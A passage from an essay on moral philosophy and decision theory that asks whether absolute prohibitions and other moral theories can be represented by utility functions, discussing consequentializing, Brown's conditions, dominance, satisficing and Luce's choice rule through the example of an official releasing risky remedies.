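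James Dreier has tried to save the moderate Humean by asking about choices that nobody could face. If the official's ranking is transitive after the relabelling, she must prefer killing when nothing milder is available to releasing the weak remedy. She can never face that choice, because offering her the weak remedy makes something milder available. But she can imagine it, and her answer might violate transitivity, so transitivity does exclude something. Filipović replies that Herb could also give all the required answers, and his preferences would look no less circular. Mamou adds that people with good reasons can fail the test when those reasons concern a different pair from the one tested. Even if the test works, it relies on what the official says about imaginary cases, and her actions alone still could not show that her ranking is intransitive.

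Mamou thinks that a description should include everything relevant to the agent, and that descriptions should be judged using a separate theory. Filipović objects that this excuses Herb, since the alternative to Fiat is extremely relevant to him.

Filipović thinks Broome's answer is also circular. Suppose Maurice would spend an evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, but would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different option, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse. Filipović thinks we cannot settle that without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally treat the two evenings differently. He would rather give up fine-grained descriptions of options and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some areas of life and not in others.

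The circle is less of a problem for moral preferences. People argue about whether a harm was avoidable, and how much that matters, without ever mentioning utility functions, so there is an independent place to look for the answer. It does mean that an observer needs moral judgements before he can say whether the official's choices are consistent. (Critics of consequentialism, who suspect that it can absorb any verdict by redescribing outcomes, raise a related worry.)

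### When the observer doesn't know her beliefs

So far the official has known what each action would do. When she doesn't, her choices depend on her beliefs as well as her utilities, so the observer can also fit her conduct by choosing which beliefs to attribute to her. Zambrano (2005) proves in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* that if an observer sees only a sequence of actions, and knows neither the agent's payoffs nor her beliefs, any sequence is consistent with maximising expected utility.

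His example is a person who either carries an umbrella or leaves it at home each day. Her utility is 1 if she carries it in the rain or leaves it at home in the sun, and 0 otherwise. We can assume that she thought rain had a probability of 3/4 on each day she carried the umbrella, and that sunshine had a probability of 3/4 on each day she left it. Her action then has an expected utility of 3/4 and the alternative has 1/4, so she maximises expected utility every day. This is true whatever the actual weather, even if she carries the umbrella only in droughts.

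This is worse than the 1-and-0 fit in one respect, because a ban on silly utility functions would not rule it out. The utility function here is sensible and never changes, and the observer fits the conduct by adjusting only the agent's supposed beliefs. An official who releases one deadly batch after another could likewise have a utility function that rewards releasing harmless batches and withholding deadly ones, provided the observer may suppose that she expected each batch to be harmless.

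Learning a little more about the umbrella carrier may not help the observer. Suppose he knows that she thinks the order of wet and dry days carries no information. Zambrano shows that the observer can still give her one fixed probability of rain and choose utilities that make her indifferent every day between carrying the umbrella and leaving it. The result no longer holds if he also knows that she began unsure how often it rains, took every frequency seriously and updated on what she saw. Her beliefs then have to follow the weather in the long run, so he can't adjust them from day to day.

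Zambrano also reviews how other kinds of knowledge let an observer test expected utility theory. Larry Epstein pointed out that the observer needs to see choices from at least two different sets of options, made with the same belief. If the official faces her three pairs on a single morning, with no new evidence in between, a cycle is again evidence against her maximising expected utility. David Pearce showed that if the observer knows her preferences, the theory rules out any action that is worse than some alternative whatever the facts turn out to be, such as paying to distribute a remedy that she knows cures nobody. Zambrano treats these results as instances of a familiar principle in the philosophy of science, that no core set of theoretical assumptions can be contradicted on its own.

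### Do lotteries bring the content back?

A natural reply is that expected utility theory was made for lotteries, and that different lotteries share outcomes. Something then recurs even if no action ever does. (If every remedy is certain to be either harmless or deadly, this adds nothing.)

The reply has some merit. Suppose the official can release or withhold each of ten remedies that differ only in the probability p of killing someone. There are 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, possible patterns. She releases a remedy when its expected utility is higher than the utility of nothing happening. As p rises from 0 to 1, that expected utility changes linearly from the utility of a harmless cure to the utility of a death, so it can cross the utility of nothing happening at most once, and she can switch between releasing and withholding at most once. Only 20 of the 1,024 patterns fit: she always releases,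 she never releases, or she switches at one of nine places in one of two directions. She cannot release at 1 in 1,000, withhold at 1 in 100 and release again at 1 in 10, however she ranks the three outcomes. If the observer also assumes that she thinks a death worse than nothing happening and a harmless cure better, 11 patterns are left.

Ruling out expected utility maximisation requires two assumptions besides stable preferences and strict choices. One is that the official believes the stated probabilities. If she distrusts the laboratory and thinks the 1-in-10 remedy is the safest, she can withhold the 1-in-100 remedy, then release the 1-in-10 one, and still maximise expected utility.

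The outcomes also have to be the same from one remedy to the next, and a moral agent could well deny that they are. She may think that a death is worse if she knowingly ran a 1-in-10 risk of causing it than if she ran a 1-in-1,000 risk, because running the higher risk was reckless. If so, each remedy risks a different kind of death, and if each kind can have any utility, all 1,024 patterns fit.

An observer can allow for recklessness and still rule out most of the 1,024 patterns. Suppose the utility of a death changes by a fixed amount for each extra percentage point of risk that she knowingly took. The expected utility of releasing, plotted against p, is then a straight line or a parabola. It can cross the utility of nothing happening at most twice, so 92 patterns fit.

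## Can every moral theory be written as a utility function?

If we see only what one official does, we can nearly always find a utility function that fits her choices. A moral theory is harder to fit because it sorts the options into right and wrong in every choice that anyone could face. Several philosophers have argued that we can still find a function for every moral theory, or at least for every plausible one. Their method, called consequentializing, is to rank outcomes so that the right acts under the theory are exactly those that lead to the highest-ranked outcome available.

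### The recipe

James Dreier described the method in 1993, and Douglas Portmore gave a similar recipe in 2007. Both take the features of an action that matter on the original theory and build them into the action's outcome. For an absolute prohibition on killing, the steps are:

1. Identify what makes an action wrong. Here it is that the official kills an innocent person.
2. Describe outcomes broadly enough to include that feature, as in "the official killed someone and b headaches went away".
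3. Rank the outcomes so that, in every choice, the right actions have the top-ranked outcomes. Every outcome in which the official kills therefore goes below every outcome in which she does not, however large b is.
4. Add the rule that an action is right if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) quotes Dreier's advice to represent an absolute constraint by giving the forbidden act a "lexically prior negative weight". Under certainty, ordinary numbers are enough, as in the earlier function that assigns b/(1 + b) to an action that kills and 1 + b/(1 + b) to any other action.

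The rewriting succeeds if the new theory is deontically equivalent to the old one, which for Brown means that the two entail exactly the same things about which actions are right or wrong. This is a much harder test than the trivial fit, because the theory's verdicts are fixed before anyone chooses and the same outcome can appear in many different choices.

The method also works on theories that have nothing to do with outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of the view that an action is right if it accords with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above outcomes in which she breaks one. Both theories make lying wrong, but for different reasons.

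### Brutus and Caesar

Some theories have more than two grades of action. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, imagines Brutus deciding what to do about Caesar:

| Action | Moral status | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Murder Caesar | Forbidden | 0 |
| Do nothing | Forbidden | 0 |
| Force Caesar to resign without killing him | Permissible | 1 |
| Put Caesar in prison | Permissible | 1 |
| Kindly ask Caesar to resign | Supererogatory | 2 |

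A supererogatory action is one that goes beyond what morality requires. The numbers are ordinal, so they don't show how much better prison is than murder. (Peterson thinks consequentialists need cardinal numbers too, and derives them from a theorem of Luce's.)

Peterson, unlike Brown, defines two theories as deontically equivalent if they always rank the available actions in the same order, whatever labels they attach to those actions. But suppose Brutus can only murder Caesar or do nothing. The two actions tie, but they would also tie if both were permissible, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether Brutus may do either of them or neither.

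Another problem with reading the labels off the numbers is that if Brutus has to maximise, asking kindly is the only right action and prison is wrong, although the table lists prison as permissible. Peterson's answer is satisficing, under which an action is permissible if its consequences are good enough and supererogatory if they are better than that. Dietrich and List instead suggest keeping two lists for each choice: the permissible options, and the options among them that a saint or hero would choose. On either approach, a utility function and an instruction to maximise it are not enough to represent supererogation.

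### Brown's three conditions

Brown thinks the recipe has limits even if we make things as easy as possible for the consequentializer. He lets "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximise. He argues that consequentialism could still be false under this definition, because there might be nothing that people ought to maximise. He compares this to the old theory of phlogiston. "Phlogiston" meant whatever substance burning things release, and the theory was still false because there was no such substance.

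In his formal model, the outcome of an action is an entire possible world. A choice consists of an agent i and a finite set A of available worlds, and a moral theory picks out the set of right ones, written Rᵢ(A). The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are the ones at the top. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions together:

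- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A). Which options are right does not depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

If dominance holds and there are no moral dilemmas, the ranking must be transitive. The official's moral reasons formed a cycle, so each of her three options was right in one pair and wrong in another. If she has all three options at once, dominance makes each of them wrong: withholding because the full remedy is available, the weak remedy because she could withhold, and the full remedy because the weak one is available. She then has no permissible option, which is a moral dilemma.

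These conditions guarantee an ordering, but some orderings cannot be represented by a real-valued utility function. One example is the ordering used by the official who gives the probability of killing strict priority over benefit, where each option is a remedy with its own risk and benefit. Her principle meets all three conditions because it is the same for everyone, always ranks some option highest, and never changes its ranking of two options when a third appears. Yet it has no real-valued utility function, so a theory can be consequentialist in Brown's sense without having one.

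### Whose killings count?

Suppose two other officials are each about to release a deadly batch of their own. The only way to stop them is for our official to release hers first, which will kill one person and cause a scandal that shuts the programme down. If the function counts all killings,

u = −(number of killings),

then releasing scores −1 and withholding scores −2, so she should kill. Robert Nozick called a theory of this kind a "utilitarianism of rights". He thought that it misses the point of rights, which limit what a person may do even when breaking one would mean fewer violations overall.

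The obvious repair is to count only the agent's own killings:

uᵢ = −(number of killings by i).

Now releasing scores −1 and withholding scores 0. But each of the other officials has a function that ranks the two worlds in the opposite order, because each of them kills somebody if our official withholds and nobody if she releases. This violates agent neutrality. If one of the others had to choose between these two worlds, that official should choose the one our official should reject.

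Consequentializers usually accept that the ranking varies from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an example about promises. Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. A bystander has no reason to prefer that Abe keep his promise, since two broken promises are worse than one. Abe does have a reason, because he is responsible for his own promises in a way that he isn't for other people's. This is plausible, and Dreier points out that such preferences also seem fitting where no wrongdoing is involved, as when each parent prefers the safety of their own children.

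Brown considers whether a single ranking could still cover everybody if it ranked pairs of a world and a person. The formula would be

u(world, person) = −(number of killings by that person in that world).

Everyone could then maximise the same thing, much as two runners can both aim at winning although they want different results. Brown rejects this because his definition requires exactly one ranking, and here many rankings always fit the same verdicts. No choice compares a world from the official's position with a world from her colleague's position, so we can change how those worlds rank against each other without changing any verdict.

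Brown's objection is serious if the aim is to show that there is one thing, the good, that everybody ought to maximise, but not if the aim is only to represent each person's moral ranking with numbers, because such numbers never supported comparisons between people.

### When do they count?

The same problem comes back within one person's life. Suppose the official knows that she will give in to pressure tomorrow and release two deadly batches, unless she releases one today and the scandal shuts the programme down. A function that counts all of her own killings tells in favour of killing today. A prohibition on killing presumably doesn't have an exception for people who expect to break it again, so the function has to take account of the date as well:

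| Which of her killings count | Withhold today, kill two tomorrow | Kill one today, kill nobody tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | −2 | −1 |
| Only today's | 0 | −1 |
| Only tomorrow's | −2 | 0 |

A function that counts only today's killings gives the right answer today. But tomorrow the agent needs a function that counts tomorrow's killings, and it ranks the two histories in the opposite order.

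Carl Shulman made this criticism in the comments on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, a LessWrong post about Peterson's argument. He agreed that an infinite or lexically prior penalty on lying at the present moment can represent a strict rule against lying, but objected that the next moment requires a new function that penalizes lying at that moment, so there is no stable "Kantian utility function" over histories of the world. Describing the penalty as falling on lies told "now" hides this change, because "now" refers to a different time with each use.

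One commenter asked why the old penalty has to be removed. If the agent didn't lie yesterday, a penalty on yesterday's lies makes no difference to what she should do today, so she can keep the old penalties in her utility function. A reply in the thread said this works as long as she is certain that nothing she does now can affect the past. The function still has to change over time, however, because penalties on future lies must be left out until those times arrive. Otherwise they would justify a lie now to prevent more lies later.

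Another suggestion was to use a single function over whole histories, which assigns minus infinity to any history in which the agent lies and finite values to all others. This function never changes, and it never assigns a higher value to lying now to avoid lying later, because one lie already gives a history the lowest possible value. It works for an agent who can always avoid lying.

It works less well for our official, because both histories in the table contain a killing by her and so score minus infinity. The function therefore gives her no reason to kill today and no reason not to. The same thing happens if she killed somebody by mistake years ago, since every history still open to her then scores minus infinity and the function permits any choice. The commenters saw this problem and assumed that the agent never breaks the prohibition. But most absolutists think a prohibition still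 applies to someone who has already broken it.

So she can use one fixed function that stops guiding her after the first killing, or a formula that takes the date as an input, which guides her every day but can rank the same two histories differently on different days. The dated formula is closer to the original prohibition, but she can't rely on it for long-term plans, because the plan it ranks highest today may not be the one it ranks highest next week.

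### Choices with no right answer

Suppose the remedy is unstable. If the official releases it, it kills a patient, and if she locks it away, the fumes kill the storeman, so she kills someone either way. If a theory holds that killing is always wrong, both options are wrong and she faces a moral dilemma. But any complete and transitive ranking of the two options puts at least one on top, and under the consequentialist's rule any top-ranked option is right.

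Peterson replies that the ranking might be cyclic. If A's outcome ranks above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's, then each action has a better alternative, so all three are wrong. This doesn't help the official, who has only two options. A cycle of two would require each to rank strictly above the other, which the definition of strict preference excludes.

His other suggestion is that the ranking might be incomplete. If the two deaths are incomparable, neither outcome is at least as good as the other. If "best" means at least as good as every alternative, then neither option is best, so neither is right.

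Brown thinks an option should instead count as one of the best if no alternative is better. He imagines promising to show a visitor one of the very most impressive sights in Britain and taking her to Salisbury Cathedral. She can complain if she later finds out about a more impressive sight, but not if she finds out only that Stonehenge and the cathedral are incomparable, because there was still nothing more impressive to see. On this definition, a consequentialist has to permit any option that no alternative beats. A finite menu always contains at least one such option if the ranking is transitive, so the dilemma disappears again.

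Even if Peterson is right about what counts as consequentialism, neither suggestion produces a single utility function, because no function can represent a cyclic ranking and an incomplete ranking needs a set of functions.

Some consequentializers would rather give up moral dilemmas. Dreier holds that any theory that includes them is implausible, so it doesn't matter that the recipe fails on it. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, but he argues that whether they exist is a real question. Since consequentialism rules them out, he concludes that it can't be empty.

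Numbers can represent dilemmas if we drop the requirement to maximise them. Suppose each action's score is minus the number of people it kills, and an action is right only if it scores 0. Releasing the unstable remedy and locking it away both score −1, so both are wrong. These scores are still a utility function over actions, in the sense that better actions get higher numbers, but an action is now right only if it meets a fixed threshold.

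### When another option changes the verdict

Satisficing theories use a threshold that depends on which actions are available. In Brown's example, an action is right if it produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. Suppose one action would produce 100 units of well-being, a second 80 and a third 120. The threshold is 96, so the second action is wrong. If the third action would produce only 60, the threshold falls to 80 and the second action is right. This violates dominance because the second action changes from wrong to right even though the first is available and right in both cases.

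This is awkward for Peterson's treatment of supererogation, which relied on satisficing. If "good enough" depends on the best available option, as it does here, dominance fails. If it is a fixed amount, dominance holds, but a dilemma arises whenever no option reaches it. Brown's definition excludes the theory in both cases.

Theories that let people sacrifice themselves have a similar problem. Ted Sider's self/other utilitarianism permits an action if it produces the most good in total or the most good for everyone except the agent. Someone with a headache and one aspirin may give it to a stranger whose headache is milder, even though taking it herself would relieve more pain.

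Brown's counterexample uses only two people and three outcomes. A woman and a stranger have equally bad headaches. If she has two aspirins, she may take one and give the other away, or give one away and go without, since both are best for the stranger. She may not take one and leave the other in the bottle. If she has only one aspirin, she may either take it or give it away, because relieving either headache does the same total good. So taking an aspirin while the stranger goes without is wrong when there are two aspirins but right when there is one, even though giving one away and going without is available and right in both cases.

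The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless treats Sider's theory as a version of act-consequentialism with two rankings of outcomes. Two utility functions can represent the theory but one can't. This doesn't conflict with the encyclopedia's classification, because whether a theory with two rankings counts as consequentialist depends mostly on how "consequentialist" is defined.

A rule of politeness can violate dominance. Dietrich and List borrow a case from Amartya Sen in which a guest may take any piece of cake except the biggest. If she is offered a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the medium one is now the biggest, so she may take only the small one. A relation between the pieces would have to rank the medium and small ones equally to fit the first case, but rank the small one higher to fit the second. No relation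 can do both, even an intransitive one.

Listing the entire menu in the description of each piece would only bring back the trivial fit, as Dietrich and List point out.

### Recording the reasons

Dietrich and List propose to represent a moral theory by a record of which properties of the options matter in each choice, together with a weighing relation that specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is then right if the set of its properties that matter outweighs or ties with the corresponding set for each alternative.

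In the cake example, the only property that matters is being the biggest piece on offer, and lacking it outweighs having it. The medium piece has this property only when the big piece is gone, so the verdicts are right in both cases even though the weighing relation never changes. Satisficing works the same way, with "produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative" as the property that matters.

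Dietrich and List also apply the method to Bernard Williams's story of Jim and the army captain. In their version, the captain holds ten captives. If Jim kills one, the captain will free the other nine, and if Jim refuses, the captain will kill all ten. On a theory with a strict prohibition on killing, what matters is how many people die and whether the person choosing does the killing. Any option in which the chooser kills someone ranks below any option in which he doesn't, so Jim must refuse. When the captain is the one choosing, killing the ten is wrong for him because he would be doing the killing. The same record covers both men, so they don't need separate functions.

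The weighing relation doesn't have to be complete, and a set of properties doesn't even have to rank as high as itself. This allows for dilemmas. If only options that violate no rights can outweigh or tie with anything, then a choice in which every option violates a right has no permissible option.

If any property may matter, including "being this option in this choice", the method can represent every conceivable set of verdicts, and the fit is trivial again. Dietrich and List therefore want limits on which properties can count. These limits have to come from moral judgement, because the formalism does not supply them. The method also does not produce numbers, so it cannot be used to calculate expected utilities.

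A doctoral thesis from the University of Bristol, *An Investigation into the Formal Representation of Normative Moral Theories* (2026), examines the limits of what a ranking of pairs can represent. Its main result is that such a ranking can represent verdicts about permissibility if they are binary and coherent. In the theory of choice, "binary" usually means that the verdicts on pairs of options settle the verdicts on larger menus. The rule about cake isn't binary in this sense, because the small piece is the only right choice in every pair that includes it, yet the medium piece is also allowed when all three pieces are available. The thesis has a parallel result for supererogation, using a ranking of the permissible options only. It leaves non-binary theories for future work, and it also finds that the general representation is too coarse to capture some theories' properties under uncertainty.

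### Do equal verdicts make equal theories?

Dreier has argued that if the recipe produces a counterpart with exactly the same verdicts as the original theory, the two are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He suspects that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from our idea of what to choose, which would leave no way for the two theories to differ.

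S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, objects that moral theories also explain why actions are right or wrong. A Kantian and a consequentialist might agree about every action, but the Kantian thinks an action is right because it respects people as ends in themselves, and the consequentialist thinks it is right because it has the best outcome. He also thinks a deontologist can have a good reason to distinguish goodness from choice-worthiness. On a view Nozick discusses, we should maximise happiness but may not use human beings for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees and allows trade-offs, while the constraint only divides actions into permitted and forbidden, so it is hardly arbitrary to call only the happiness "good".

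A single ranking also hides the distinction, important to many deontologists, between an action being wrong and its outcome being worse. Suppose the official secretly releases a remedy that cures ten million headaches and kills one person. Someone could hold that releasing it is wrong even though the outcome is better than if the official had withheld it. The consequentialized version must rank releasing below withholding, just as it would if releasing were wrong and did no good. Schroeder calls the lost category "better-but-wrong".

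Schroeder reports Paul Hurley's objection that the rewriting also works in the other direction, so we can "deontologize" a consequentialist theory. A LessWrong commenter gave the simplest version, a theory whose only duty is to always choose the action that maximises utility. Peterson's main argument was that we should be consequentialists because consequentialists can account for rights and duties, while their rivals can't account for the importance of consequences. Hurley's objection undermines this argument, because if each side can reproduce the other's verdicts, the ability to do so is no evidence for either.

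Consequentializers such as Portmore think a theory's consequentialist counterpart is a different and better theory, because it combines common-sense verdicts with the attractive idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. As Schroeder points out, this is incompatible with Dreier's argument, since a theory can't be more plausible than itself. Mark Schroeder, a different philosopher, doubts that the idea is still attractive after the rewriting. Each person is now supposed to maximise what is "good relative to her", and it isn't clear that this has much to do with what is good.

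Christopher Howard makes a related objection, that the consequentialized explanation focuses on the agent rather than the victim. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural reason to refuse is the value of the person you would kill. In the consequentialized theory, the reason seems to be that you ought to prefer outcomes in which you don't kill anyone yourself, which is rather self-centred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the consequentializer's reply that you owe the sixth person respect, which is why you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill her, and that preference in turn makes killing her wrong. This reply includes the victim in the explanation, but it still places a ranking of outcomes between the respect and the wrongness, and a Kantian can fairly ask why we need it.

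A more modest reason to consequentialize is that it is useful. Seth Lazar does it to apply decision theory to a deontological theory and work out what to do when the facts are uncertain. He doesn't have to claim that the resulting theory is true. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who build models of this kind, acknowledge that their models misrepresent or obscure a deontologist's justifications. Usefulness is probably the best reason to want a utility function over actions.

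Schroeder is not convinced even here, because he thinks the format influences what people include. His example is cost-effectiveness analysis in health care. Its simplest form adds up health benefits without considering how they are distributed. Economists know how to include distribution but rarely do. In a 1996 discussion of the design of one standard measure of health, Christopher Murray cited evidence that most people think distribution matters, but he left distribution out because the evidence on the details conflicted.

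Risk is also where the missing explanation matters most. Brown's proof covers only choices in which each action leads to one definite world, so a counterpart that passes his test has matched the original theory only for those choices. Whether an official may use a remedy that might kill depends on why killing is prohibited. A tiny chance of death may count for very little if killing is wrong because a death by the official's hand is a terrible outcome, but the size of the chance may hardly matter if killing is wrong because nobody may gamble with another person's life to cure headaches. The same utility function could fit both views for every remedy whose effects are certain.

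## Does an absolute prohibition need an infinite number?

Whether an absolute prohibition needs an infinite number depends on what the numbers are for. They can represent how an agent ranks her actions, predict how often she will choose each one, or determine which risks she should take. Philosophers often assume that the number must be infinite. Schroeder, for example, writes that a consequentialist can restate an absolute constraint against lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

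### Ranking actions

If the numbers only record a ranking, finite ones are enough. This is because the extended reals have the same order as the ordinary numbers from 0 to 1, both ends included. To convert one into the other, give each real number x the number

f(x) = ½ + x / (2(1 + |x|)),

where |x| is x without its sign, and set f(−∞) = 0 and f(+∞) = 1. A larger x always gets a larger f(x), and every number from 0 to 1 belongs to exactly one x. Suppose the official assigns 0 to withholding, 9 to a harmless remedy and −∞ to a remedy that kills. The conversion gives 0.5, 0.95 and 0, which is the same ranking.

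We can convert any utility function with infinite values in this way, so the extended reals can't represent any ranking that the reals can't. They therefore don't help with the official who gives the probability of killing strict priority over benefit. The conversion does lose the arithmetic of infinity. Adding 9 to −∞ gives −∞, but adding their converted values, 0.95 and 0, gives 0.95. This loss doesn't matter here because a ranking involves no addition.

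The earlier function for yes-or-no prohibitions was finite too. Writing it with an explicit penalty shows how large the penalty has to be. Let v be 1 if the remedy kills someone and 0 if it does not, and let

u = b/(1 + b) − Kv,

where K is the penalty for killing. If K = 2, withholding scores 0, every harmless remedy scores between 0 and 1, and every killing scores between −2 and −1. So no benefit can lift a killing above a harmless act.

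A penalty of 1 would be just enough, and it gives the earlier function with every number lowered by 1. With K = 0.9, a killing that cured nine headaches would tie with withholding, and one that cured ten would score higher.

Smith mentions a finite function of the same kind, in which one headache scores −1, two score −1½, three score −1¾ and so on, while a death scores −2. He objects that this function values different people's wellbeing differently, since the first headache lowers the score by 1 and the third by only ¼. But that is a problem only if the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful, and in an ordinal function only the order of the scores is meaningful.

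Using −∞ for every killing also has a cost, even under certainty. It gives the same number to killing one person to cure ten million headaches, killing one person for no benefit at all, and killing a hundred people. An absolutist might accept that the first two are equally bad, but few would say the same of one death and a hundred. The earlier function that subtracts 1 for each death, −n + b/(1 + b), keeps all three apart. (An official who does think all killings are equally bad can give every killing −2.)

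### Infinity as a label for "not allowed"

In constrained optimisation, infinity is often just a way to mark an option as not allowed. Suppose a delivery firm wants the cheapest route that breaks no traffic law. It can search only the legal routes, or it can search all routes and add a penalty to the cost of each, 0 if the route is legal and +∞ if it isn't. Both searches give the same answer as long as some legal route has a finite cost. Mathematicians call this penalty an indicator function. The firm can use it without believing that driving the wrong way down a one-way street is infinitely bad, and a programmer could replace it with an instruction to skip illegal routes.

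An official can use −∞ in the same way, to rule out the options that kill. But when every option is labelled −∞, as with the unstable remedy, the label doesn't help the official choose. An optimiser would classify the problem as infeasible.

Programmers also use large finite penalties, which work if the penalty exceeds anything the firm could gain by breaking the rule. Economists have mostly modeled people who follow moral rules in the same way. *Modeling exogenous moral norms* (Tippit, 2014) reviews six of these models, several of which show how much can be done with a finite penalty.

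Matthew Rabin's 1995 model comes closest to b/(1 + b) − Kv. An activity gives the agent a benefit v between 0 and 1 (not the yes-or-no v above) and causes social harm with probability q. One type of agent scores the activity at v − q. The other follows a rule of deducting 1 from v if q exceeds a limit y, and nothing otherwise. Since v is always below 1, the deduction is enough to rule the activity out.

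If y equals v, the two types behave identically. If both are 0.3, for example, both agents act when q is 0.2 and refrain when q is 0.4. Rabin shows that they can behave differently when they choose what to find out about the harm, and that the rule-follower is then more likely to cause it.

Richard Dowell, Robert Goldfarb and William Griffith (1998) use multiplication instead of Rabin's subtraction. In their model, utility is A(I) × f(X), where f(X) is the value of the person's goods and A(I) is a factor that shrinks as her action becomes more immoral. If A(I) is 0 for every immoral action, no quantity of goods can compensate for one, because any number times 0 is 0. Zero can therefore represent an absolute prohibition, which people usually represent with infinity. It has the same drawback as infinity, because all forbidden actions rank equally. Tippit also finds it odd that an immoral act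 should cancel the value of everything else the person has.

Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina (2010) add moral constraints to cost-benefit analysis. In their simplest version, an act with benefit B and cost C is permissible if B − C − K is positive. A very high K, which Tippit says represents absolutism, strictly represents a very high threshold, because any B above C + K still makes the act permissible. The same is true of another version, ln(B − C) − K. The logarithm grows slowly but without limit, so with K = 20 a net benefit of about 485 million is enough.

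Joseph Heath's 2008 model scores each action for moral appropriateness and adds the expected utility of its outcomes. In Tippit's example, three actions have appropriateness scores of 10, 6 and 0. Their totals are 13.2, 11 and 5.8, so the agent chooses the most appropriate one. Tippit treats a score of 0 as barring an action, but the addition doesn't guarantee this. A forbidden action with a score of 0 and an expected utility of 10 would total 10, beating an action with a score of 6 and an expected utility of 3, which would total 9. The model bars forbidden actions through a separate step that Heath calls pruning, in which the agent removes the impermissible options before she considers what she wants.

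Pruning matches what many absolutists say about themselves, but it can't describe someone who breaks her own rules. Timur Kuran (1998) lets the agent break a moral constraint and feel guilty as a result. He uses "moral overload" for situations in which none of the actions available to her satisfies her values. An official who believes she must never release a deadly remedy might still release one under pressure, and anyone predicting her behaviour has to allow for that.

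### Predicting how often she refuses

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule in 1959 for people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. Each option gets a positive number w, and the probability that the person chooses it is its share of the total for the menu:

P(a) = w(a) / (the sum of w over all the options).

If withholding has 9 and releasing has 1, the official withholds 90% of the time. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (2024) describes the rule as equivalent to the multinomial logit model, which economists use extensively. In that form, the utility of an option is the natural logarithm of w, so the difference in utility between two options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other:

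u(withhold) − u(release) = ln(P(withhold) / P(release)).

| Probability of withholding | Odds | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 to 0 | no finite number |

Each tenfold rise in the odds adds about 2.3 to the difference in utility. If an absolute prohibition means that the official never releases a deadly remedy, no finite difference is large enough. The infinity comes from taking the logarithm of w. On Luce's original scale, a w of 0 for releasing would represent the prohibition, although his theorem requires every w to be positive. The 2024 characterisation also covers choice probabilities of zero.

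No amount of data could establish that the difference is infinite. An official who withholds with probability 0.999 has a 37% chance of withholding a thousand times in a row, so a perfect record over a thousand days is compatible with a difference of 6.9.

The frequencies also don't show whether she accepts an absolute prohibition. A committed absolutist who signs the wrong form one day in a thousand gets a value of 6.9. Someone with a high threshold who has never met a large enough benefit could follow the prohibition with probability 1.

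Peterson instead uses Luce's theorem to get cardinal moral values that an absolutist could accept. He thinks consequentialists need cardinal values to calculate expected utilities, to average the results of following a rule, and to add up the values of successive decisions. The usual method derives them from preferences between gambles, but it relies on the continuity axiom, which he thinks Kant and Nozick would reject.

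So he replaces choice frequencies with degrees of certainty. The probability attached to an action is now the probability that it has the highest moral status on the menu, according to some moral theory. He assumes that these probabilities obey Luce's choice axiom. If A is part of a larger menu B, then

P(x is best in B) = P(x is best in A) × P(the best option in B is in A).

Luce's axiom was originally about choice, and Peterson illustrates it with a woman ordering wine from a list of two reds and two whites. Her probability of choosing each bottle shouldn't depend on whether she picks it directly or decides on a colour first. If she is indifferent at both stages, that probability is ½ × ½ = ¼.

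Suppose the official is 90% certain that withholding is best, 8% certain that the weak remedy is, and 2% certain that the full remedy is. These probabilities can serve as the values. If the weak remedy becomes unavailable, the axiom keeps the ratio of the other two probabilities the same, so the probability that withholding is best rises to 0.90/0.92, or about 98%. Any other values that satisfy the theorem are these three multiplied by a constant, so their ratios are meaningful, and withholding has 45 times the value of the full remedy.

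Peterson thinks an absolutist's values are finite because nobody can be entirely certain about a particular act in the real world. A bullet meant for one person might hit a future dictator instead, and someone who thinks she promised to return a library book today may have misremembered. The absolutist's conviction that murder is infinitely worse than refraining becomes a probability close to 1 that one ought not to murder.

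These values measure how certain the official is that an act is wrong, not how wrong it is. She might be 99.9% certain that she should not lie about a remedy's flavour, but only 90% certain that she should not kill one patient to save two. Her values would then make the lie look far worse than the killing, each compared with its alternative.

The doubt also need not apply to the acts that an absolutist's principle is about. Peterson accepts that we can perhaps be certain about acts as a thought experiment describes them, and the principle is about acts of that kind, such as releasing a remedy that is sure to kill. If the absolutist is certain that withholding the remedy is better, releasing it gets a probability of 0, and the theorem doesn't apply.

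The choice axiom is doubtful when two options are nearly identical. Suppose the official is 90% certain that withholding is better than releasing the full remedy as tablets, so the values of the two options are in the ratio 9 to 1. If the remedy also comes as a syrup, with the same effects and the same value as the tablets, her certainty that withholding is best falls to 9/11, or 82%. With tablets and eight flavours of syrup, it falls to 50%. But new flavours are clearly no reason to become less certain that killing is wrong. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which a commuter's bus service adds buses of a second colour.

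### Refusing every risk

Now suppose the numbers have to guide the official's choices under risk. Let withholding be worth 0 and a harmless cure be worth 1, and let D be the utility of releasing the remedy and killing someone. If the remedy kills with probability p, the expected utility of releasing it is pD + (1 − p). She withholds it only if this is below 0, which means that

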